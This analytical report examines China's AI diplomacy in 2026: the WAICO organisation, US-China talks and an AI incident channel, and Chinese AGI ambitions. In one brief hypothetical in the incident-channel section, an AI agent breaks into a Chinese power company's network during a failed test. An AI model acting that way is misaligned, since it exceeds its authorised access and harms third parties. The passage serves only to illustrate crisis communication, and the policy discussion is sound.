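The list includes many of China's and Russia's usual partners, but also several large democracies that deal with both China and the West. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows. Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa also signed. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group linked to the OECD, so joining WAICO did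 not require them to break with the West.

The absentees include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and every EU member. India stayed out although it belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, in which China is a leading member. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not on the list either. Both are building large data centres around American chips, which gives them a reason not to offend Washington.

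Some friendly countries did not sign. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand was not among the 37 signatories. Singapore did not sign either, although it had chosen Qwen for its national AI programme. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, around 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to the conference's high-level meeting, so many of those represented did not sign.

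China has attracted wealthy members to a new institution before. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it launched a decade earlier, had 57 founding members, including Britain, France and Germany, despite American objections. But the bank had $100 billion in authorised capital, and its European members hoped for contracts and influence. WAICO has announced no comparable fund, and many governments now treat AI as a security matter.

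### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi addressed the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July, the day after the signing. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He presented WAICO as China's answer to the needs of developing countries and warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

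Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found the open-source pledge notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese developers could keep publishing their models' weights. Officials had spent the previous weeks discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models. Xi's pledge made a general ban on open releases harder to reconcile with his policy, though it did not rule out limits on foreign access. The draft export controls that followed in October allowed open releases under automatic licences.

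Xi also offered specific help over the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars
- centres for applying AI, run jointly with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

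The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of roughly 130 developing countries. Still, a few trained officials can make a difference in a small ministry, and a weather warning system can save lives without its users needing advanced computing. All three offers come from China itself, which could have made them without WAICO.

In the passage on security, Xi urged countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no government, but American restrictions on chips and models were the obvious target. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in The Strategist by an Australian security think tank, calls this brazen because Beijing has itself turned trade, data and rare earths into security matters.

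The charge has merit in AI too. Three months before the speech, Chinese authorities blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. China's draft export controls would still let foreigners use its models, but both governments now restrict AI technology on security grounds.

The Strategist also describes the call for openness as self-interested. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. His explanation fits a country that is behind and implies that Beijing will care less about openness if it catches up. It does not show that open models are bad for the countries that receive them.

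### WAICO and the UN Global Dialogue

The UN had held its own meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva earlier that month. The General Assembly created the Dialogue in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts. The panel assesses evidence on AI and reports its findings to the Dialogue, where governments discuss them with companies, researchers and civil society.

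| | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Treaty among its members | General Assembly resolution |
| States taking part | 38 founders by November 2026; others may join | Open to all 193 UN members |
| Form | Permanent organisation in Shanghai | Annual meeting, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| Main work | Training, projects, matching supply with demand, standards | Exchange of views on policy |
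| Scientific advice | None described in the published summaries | Independent panel |

On paper the two bodies complement each other. The Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak but does not run training courses or install systems. WAICO is meant to do practical work and promises to support the UN. In Shanghai, Secretary-General António Guterres called the new organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that every nation needs a seat at the table, which so far only the Dialogue offers.

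WAICO and the UN could still compete for the attention of small foreign ministries, which have few AI specialists and may send them where money or equipment is available. If WAICO's members agree on standards in Shanghai first, they can go to UN talks in Geneva or New York with a common position that other countries had no part in. China would then have influenced the UN's work without formally challenging it.

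The United States has kept its distance from both the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Dialogue. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Beijing can therefore present itself as the great power that supports the UN, even though the Dialogue cannot restrict what China does.

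### What WAICO has done since July

In the four months after the ceremony, WAICO gained signatures and ratifications but little else that the public could see. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes the late July signings, most of them by ambassadors and other diplomats in China. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

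Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join, and ratifying or accepting it makes the commitment formal. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Three days later Xinhua quoted the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that China was the first country to ratify. Guo still spoke of a preparatory process and of making the organisation operational, and said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported.

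WAICO has yet to show that it can do anything China could not do alone, though it is only four months old and most members need time for parliamentary approval. The clearest advantage of membership so far is in the October draft of China's export controls, where China promises further help with technology exports between WAICO members. No other member has publicly offered anything similar.

### Dependence on China, or help that countries want?

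Critics see WAICO as a rival to Western-led bodies and expect it to make developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. Their best argument starts with its matching service. SESEC points out that most members have limited technological capabilities, so a member looking for a supplier through WAICO will usually find a Chinese one. Chinese engineers then install the system, staff learn to use it through Chinese courses, and common standards make it easier to buy from the same supplier again. Even if a government chooses freely at each step, it could find after ten years that changing supplier is too expensive.

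Schaefer describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to the Global Partnership on AI and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to that of the Belt and Road and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The Strategist's main concern is political content, and it predicts that China will export norms that ignore human and political rights. Several of WAICO's members would be unlikely to object.

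Open weights weaken this argument but do not refute it. A ministry that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it even if Beijing objects. A closed model on a Chinese company's servers, or a national data centre that needs Chinese maintenance, gives the supplier much more power. The danger therefore depends on which products WAICO promotes.

In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan gives another reason to doubt China's promises. She writes that Taiwan is developing a language model in traditional Chinese characters, with data from its own ethnic minorities, to rely less on Chinese models. Beijing would be very unlikely to support that effort, even though it calls for respect for other cultures.

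The case for WAICO begins with the fact that very few countries have a frontier AI laboratory. The state newspaper Economic Daily argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that the rules are fragmented. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the UN's scientific panel has made a similar point. According to Xiao, the panel concluded that the "AI divide" increasingly depends on who can shape AI, as well as who can access it.

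This argument gained an example in June 2026, when Washington's ban on foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos. A hospital or bank abroad that had built a service on either model would have lost that service through no fault of its own. A second supplier, even a Chinese one, makes such a customer less dependent on the first. Costigan thinks China's offer of protection against exclusion is more persuasive in countries without frontier laboratories than in Washington.

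Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. Cameroon's regulator presented membership as a place beside major technological powers, and said the organisation's purpose was to structure cooperation and promote human-centred governance. Such statements show that governments value the recognition, but they are weak evidence of demand because hosts and guests at a ceremony rarely criticise each other. The membership of countries with other options, such as Brazil and Indonesia, is stronger evidence.

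The Strategist doubts that China can turn this interest into lasting rules. It notes that China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but few states supported it. The comparison is less discouraging for Beijing than it looks, because the space treaty asked states to accept limits on their armed forces, while WAICO offers them training and technology and has few publicly known demands. Those terms should help it recruit members but make it harder to get them to do anything demanding together. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than China's earlier ones but will not be convinced until a broader range of countries signs.

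Both assessments can be true of the same country. Tanzania, for instance, might get a weather service it badly needs and also come to depend on the company that maintains it. On present evidence, WAICO looks more like an offer than a bloc, because its members have kept their other partnerships and have no known obligation to buy Chinese products. This judgment would change if the Council adopted standards that only Chinese suppliers could easily meet. It would be stronger if the matching service helped members install French or American models when those suited them better.

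## Talks between Beijing and Washington on AI risk

The American and Chinese governments have agreed several times since November 2023 to talk about the risks of AI. Neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build, and the two governments often describe their agreements differently.

### The Biden years

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks should address the risks of advanced AI systems and make those systems safer. China's account listed AI as one of several subjects for dialogue.

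Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two governments published separate accounts instead of a joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

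Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific position on AI that the two countries share, but it is a statement, not a treaty. It provides for no inspections and does not define human control. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would arguably have complied with it. Agreement was probably easier because neither country had to give up anything it was known to want.

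### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 for a summit with Xi. Fudan University (2026) credits the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports less certainty among specialists about what the newly announced channels would achieve. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two official accounts and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity". The White House emphasized practical deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine, so both could claim stability while meaning different things by it.

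In July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue for Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after many countries had joined WAICO. Some Americans likewise see China's interest in talks as a sign of weakness.

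Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. They mainly discussed trade, but also AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

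China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva talks. Moving the subject to trade negotiators suited Beijing in one respect, because such negotiators are used to trading concessions and China's main complaint about AI is about limits on what it can buy. But the move gained Beijing little as long as the Americans refused to discuss chips.

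### The Washington summit

Xi and Trump talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. China's foreign ministry published its account first, and *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes it at length. According to the ministry, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse, and that AI must stay under human control. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like a reference to export controls.

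According to the same account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. But a few hours earlier, he had written on social media that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so the more cooperative remarks come only from the Chinese side.

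The governments then published their lists of results a day apart. The entries on AI are nearly identical, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
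| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Also agreed | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the term does not limit the dialogue to systems far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs never uses it in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Chinese list does not mention intellectual property in AI either, although American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation two weeks before the summit.

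Neither text limits what developers may train, release or sell, and neither requires a government to share anything specific. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials thus publicly ruled out a binding agreement, which China had not asked for either.

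CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### How an incident channel might work

If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials might take this for an attack ordered by Washington and retaliate. If the American government learned of the accident in time, it could use the channel to explain to Beijing what had happened and help stop the agent. This could prevent a confrontation, though it would not make AI systems safer.

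For the channel to work, officials have to know when to call. The White House has not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

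Participants at the Shanghai AI conference in July had discussed ways to fill such gaps. Graylin and colleagues describe one of the proposals, which called for a common list of incident types, a standard reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which cases are urgent. It was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave American and Soviet ships rules and signals for operating near each other. That agreement did not require the two navies, which remained adversaries, to trust each other's intentions.

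The comparison with navies is weak in one respect, because a navy knows where its ships are, while a government may learn of an AI incident late or not at all, especially if someone abroad has downloaded the model. China's practice of publishing model weights makes this problem worse for Beijing, which could hardly warn Washington about copies that neither it nor the developer can track.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

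In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

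Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that a few days later Washington moved to stop several other countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. The measure mattered to Chinese developers because they still trained their best models largely on chips they accessed through partners abroad.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. Trump told the leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

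According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called in the meeting for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two leaders' approaches differed mostly in emphasis, although Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents them as a contrast. Both governments had already agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, and Xinhua's account records no proposal from Xi for global regulation. Xi also urged APEC members to use more AI in their industries and called it an engine of growth.

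BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, saying the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails for managing AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, although Chinese officials would have had good reason to publicize one. It is best not to rely on the claim until either government confirms it.

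It is unclear whether the round of the AI dialogue due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes described it as still to come. Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions an action plan for the wider relationship but no session of the dialogue. Since the leaders discussed AI, either government could say that their conversation counted as the promised round. But the two presidents are unlikely to have compared testing methods in an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran.

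The leaders' next meeting should be in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who says farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Chen thinks the governments may start with easy subjects to build trust. On that view, the AI dialogue will make little progress until other parts of the relationship improve.

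### What Beijing wants in return

Graylin asked people at the Shanghai conference what China wanted from the United States. They complained most about export controls and about American lists of restricted companies, while tariffs had become less important to them. These were their main requests:

| Request | How they presented it |
|---|---|
| Take companies off sanctions, export-control and risk lists | The most frequent request; a cheap sign of good faith |
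| Access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips | More achievable than access to the most advanced chipmaking machines |
| Joint investment in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries | Preferably under a new name, separate from the Belt and Road |
| Restraint by both sides in business competition | Beijing would press Chinese exporters to compete less fiercely |

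Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off the lists, while Huawei has accepted that it will stay on them. The requests came from conversations, so they are not a formal negotiating position, and companies have their own reasons to put delisting first. But the requests match complaints that Chinese diplomats made in Geneva two years earlier.

Several people Graylin met argued that developers with little compute will test their models less thoroughly, so the United States would let China have more chips if it cared about safety. Testing does take compute, but Graylin also found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations and not as a research priority. They might well spend any extra compute on training stronger models.

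China's offers in return are modest. Several people told Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin expects proposals about AI escaping human control to fail with Chinese regulators, who mostly worry about political content. The two countries are more likely to work together against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for hacking or for biological or chemical weapons. Xi's repeated references to human control therefore do not mean that the agencies below him are working on the problem.

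A sceptic would say that this bargain favours Beijing, because delisted companies would gain technology while the United States would gain only goodwill. Graylin accepts that this describes Beijing's motives but thinks a trial would still benefit both countries. Washington could take a few companies off the lists on certain conditions and put them back if China broke its word. Relisting would not fully undo the concession, because the companies would keep the chips they had bought in the meantime. Agreeing on a vocabulary for incidents or recognising each other's tests would be much less risky and would not require any delisting.

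Trust is also a problem on the Chinese side. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its promises. The new limits on remote access to chips, which came days before a friendly summit, must have strengthened that doubt.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Calls for restraint from the country in second place invite suspicion, because a slowdown could help it catch up. Whether it would depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and both countries improve at the same steady speed:

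| Agreement | Gap in capability | Time until China reaches today's American level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays the same | 7 months |
| Only American developers stop | Disappears after 7 months | 7 months |
| Both may go no further than today's American level | Disappears after 7 months | 7 months |
| Both stop for a year where they are | Stays the same | 19 months |
| Both halve their speed | Stays the same | 14 months |

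China would gain a great deal if the United States alone paused AI development, or if both countries accepted the same ceiling. But a freeze by both countries would preserve the American lead and delay China's progress, so a government that wanted only to catch up should reject it.

But even an equal freeze could help China if the alternative were a growing American lead. Anthropic's models appear to have improved faster since the company began using AI heavily in its own research, and a freeze would interrupt that process. Labs that are behind can also keep studying the leader's published methods while training is paused. Trump seems to reason similarly from the American side. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

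Beijing has not asked for a slowdown in these talks, though the suspicion is reasonable. Xi has asked for dialogue, human control and the prevention of misuse, and he wants AI to spread faster. Chinese developers could meet all these requests without delaying any model. His statements are weak evidence that he wants restraint, mainly because they commit China to so little, whether it is ahead or behind in AI.

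On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to slow or cap frontier development. A cap works like the common ceiling in the table, so Chinese approval of one would not by itself show much concern about safety. Approval would be stronger evidence of concern if Beijing also promised to hold its own developers to the cap and let outsiders verify compliance. A Chinese offer to freeze both countries at their current levels would be stronger evidence still, because China would be agreeing to stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted.

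China was still calling for human control of AI after its models had begun to catch up, which counts against the sceptics' view that Beijing talked about AI risk only because it was behind. It made the call in October 2023, when its models were well behind, and Xi was still making it in September 2026, after Kimi K3 had, by one careful estimate, come within about five months of the American frontier. Chinese leaders had also begun to give safety more prominence in their speeches.

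This counts against the idea that the calls simply rise and fall with the gap. It does not show what China would do if it led, because China was still behind throughout, and by November the gap seemed to be widening again. Diplomats also tend to repeat a phrase once their president has used it. Beijing's treatment of its own developers is better evidence. The export controls it drafted in October would still let developers publish the weights of even their largest models, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's wish to prevent misuse.

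## What Chinese leaders and developers say they are aiming for

The Chinese government has publicly aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017, though its plans deal mostly with uses for the technology. Several company founders say they want to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba wants superintelligence. Few of them expect a Chinese company to overtake the American leaders soon.

### Official plans

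Thome describes the targets in the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the rest of the world and make AI a new source of growth. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs and make AI integral to its economy. By 2030, it was to be the "world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles. The phrase could therefore mean either the leading center or one of several major ones, though English translators usually choose the first meaning.

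The State Council wrote the 2017 plan five years before ChatGPT, when officials were thinking mainly of facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an essay from early 2025, the government spent only about $300 million on its AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small studies. The plan shows a wish to lead, but a country could become the main centre of AI innovation, as officials then understood it, without having the best language model.

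In the spring of 2023, the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained it as general-purpose AI. The industry ministry then made it a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects the ministry described needed data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth as many as the largest American clusters had.

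In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, a meeting at which an expert briefs the leaders. According to the official account, Xi Jinping told them to recognise the gaps and redouble their efforts, to rely on China's own strength, and to emphasise applications. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) identifies the expert as Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. For Zheng, AGI means machines that can cope with physical surroundings and people as well as data. So the leaders chose an adviser who takes AGI seriously, but how much he told them about it isn't public.

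The five-year plan of March 2026 is stronger evidence than the Politburo's 2023 wording that Beijing means artificial general intelligence (AGI) by *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The plan calls for exploring paths to it and, in a separate sentence, for developing general-purpose large models. Qian argues that the term can hardly mean general-purpose AI if the plan lists that separately. But the plan calls only for exploration, whereas AI Plus sets numerical targets, and the plan's summary leaves AGI out. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AI will surpass people at nearly everything within years.

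### What Xi means by control

In January 2026 Xi warned a Politburo study session about losing control of future technologies in general. On 17 July, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he applied the warning to AI. He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in DigiChina's forum that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI.

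Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. Chinese officials have long said that AI should be *kekong*, or controllable. Arcesati explains that this can mean political control, security against hackers, or a preference for domestic over foreign technology. The word Xi used in July for loss of control, *shikong*, is closer to describing an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. He also distinguished "inherent" risks, which may mean flaws in the models themselves, from "secondary" ones.

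Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, calls the remarks groundbreaking. A leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Chinese regulation offers some support for this view. In *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the host points out that China's national safety standards explicitly cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

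Arcesati is more cautious. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay on human control that was about preserving human judgement and power in general. A society could lose both by relying too much on obedient machines, even if no AI system escaped its control. Graylin also found that regulators still worry mostly about political content. Xi's words show at most that the idea of AI slipping out of control has reached the top of the party.

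The dispute bears on China's aims because a leader who expected AI to be merely better industrial software would have little reason to fear losing control of it. Xi may take very powerful AI seriously, or he may want to sound responsible to a foreign audience. Either way, his words do not show that he wants China to build it first. The speech does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Xi objected to American dominance, without claiming it for China, when he said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

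### What the companies say

Liang Wenfeng named AGI as the aim when he founded DeepSeek. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, he said that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. A year later he told the same outlet that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and original work, not the year or two that people spoke of, and that China would always be a follower if this did not change. In *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity, he says that OpenAI cannot stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed.

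The fullest evidence of Liang's views is a leaked record of a meeting with investors in May 2026. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed the record is authentic. But according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), an institution involved in the investment told a Chinese newspaper that the meeting took place and that the contents were credible. The English version is a software transcript that doesn't identify the speakers and may contain wrong names and numbers, so its general argument is more reliable than any single figure.

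The Chinese outlet Elsewhere separately collected 52 remarks from the meeting, some slightly reworded, in which Liang describes AGI as the company's one main line of work and products as by-products. He compares the route there to a staircase. In his account, models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to work as agents in 2026, and next they must learn continuously from experience, as an employee does. After that they could develop better AI themselves, and robots would follow only then. He says DeepSeek's models should first be useful to its own researchers, because he considers this the fastest way to AGI.

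Liang's more modest stated goal for the contest with the United States is to cut the gap to six months, then to three, using a fraction of the compute. He says the two countries have almost equal talent but differ in resources. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now, while China makes AI cheap for the world. The dangers of AGI never came up in nearly four hours.

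Pursuing AGI and trying to overtake the United States are therefore separate aims, and Liang has clearly declared only the first. If his plan worked, pursuing the first could also advance the second, since a developer whose models speed up its own research might not stay three months behind. But Anthropic already uses its models this way and has more compute.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that the company's "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI". He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do 80% of what people can do would create the largest industry in the world. In September 2025 he called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence, a system that improves itself and surpasses humans in every area. Qian explains that Wu thinks such a system would have to gather new data from the physical world and use it to improve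 its own training, because learning only from what people have already written wouldn't be enough.

Other company heads disagree about whether AGI is the right goal. ChinaTalk quotes the first four in this table, and Qian the last:

| Speaker | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Z.ai | Plan for AGI on the basis of large models and "aim to lead the world" |
| Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years |
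| Yan Junjie | MiniMax | The road to AGI is like the Long March |
| Robin Li | Baidu | Today's best AI is far from AGI, and nobody yet knows how to get there |
| Ren Zhengfei | Huawei | China should concentrate on using AI for practical problems |

Even Chinese developers who say "AGI" may mean something less dramatic by it than American developers do. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

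### Their own odds of overtaking

On 10 January 2026, researchers from rival companies spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing held by Tsinghua University and Z.ai (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists the speakers). The moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to take the lead within three to five years. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered "Below 20 percent" and added that even 20% was very optimistic (Liu, *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*).

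Lin gave compute as the reason, saying that Alibaba used most of its compute to deliver current products, while OpenAI had enough to explore designs for future models. American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was much more hopeful. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) summarises his argument that Chinese teams catch up quickly once someone has shown that a method works, as they did with electric cars. To lead, he said, China would also need better access to advanced chips, business customers more willing to pay, and more people willing to take risks on untested ideas. When the moderator asked which company was most likely to introduce the next major method by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. He was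 mainly optimistic about China's ability to follow others' advances, and Liang had also framed the problem in terms of following in 2024.

Lin's estimate deserves some weight because he gave it in public, in front of competitors, and it did not flatter his employer. But he had some interest in giving a low estimate, since a developer who blames a shortage of compute is also asking for more of it. He and Yao also spoke six months before Kimi K3 appeared. A low estimate does not rule out a determined attempt, since a company might well spend a great deal of money for even a one-in-five chance of leading the largest industry in history.

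### Is China racing towards AGI?

Talk of an AI race comes largely from Washington. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the United States cannot lose "the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Kristy Loke, another of Graylin's co-authors, thinks China's emphasis on openness implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

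In an essay of early 2025, ChinaTalk presented a debate about China's pursuit of AGI between an invented Believer and Skeptic, and judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. China had no central AGI project or nationwide effort to pool resources. It added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for about ten clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres. Regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

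Later work from 2026 supports parts of this. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, though Liang and Wu are exceptions. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts the American pursuit of AGI with Chinese companies' large-scale deployment of "good enough" AI. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told his colleagues that getting AI to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

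Those who believe China is pursuing AGI point first to the laboratories that name it as their aim and to the money behind them. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years, some of it for large computing centres. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have their own AGI initiatives. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, which he called a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

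The money is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bank's programme also covers robots, new materials and biological manufacturing. The lack of giant clusters is ambiguous too. The Believer blames American export controls, while the Skeptic replies that anyone convinced of AGI would have gathered the available chips in one place. The Skeptic is more persuasive, at least about 2025. Export controls may explain why China has fewer chips, but a shortage should have made a government in a hurry more careful about scattering them.

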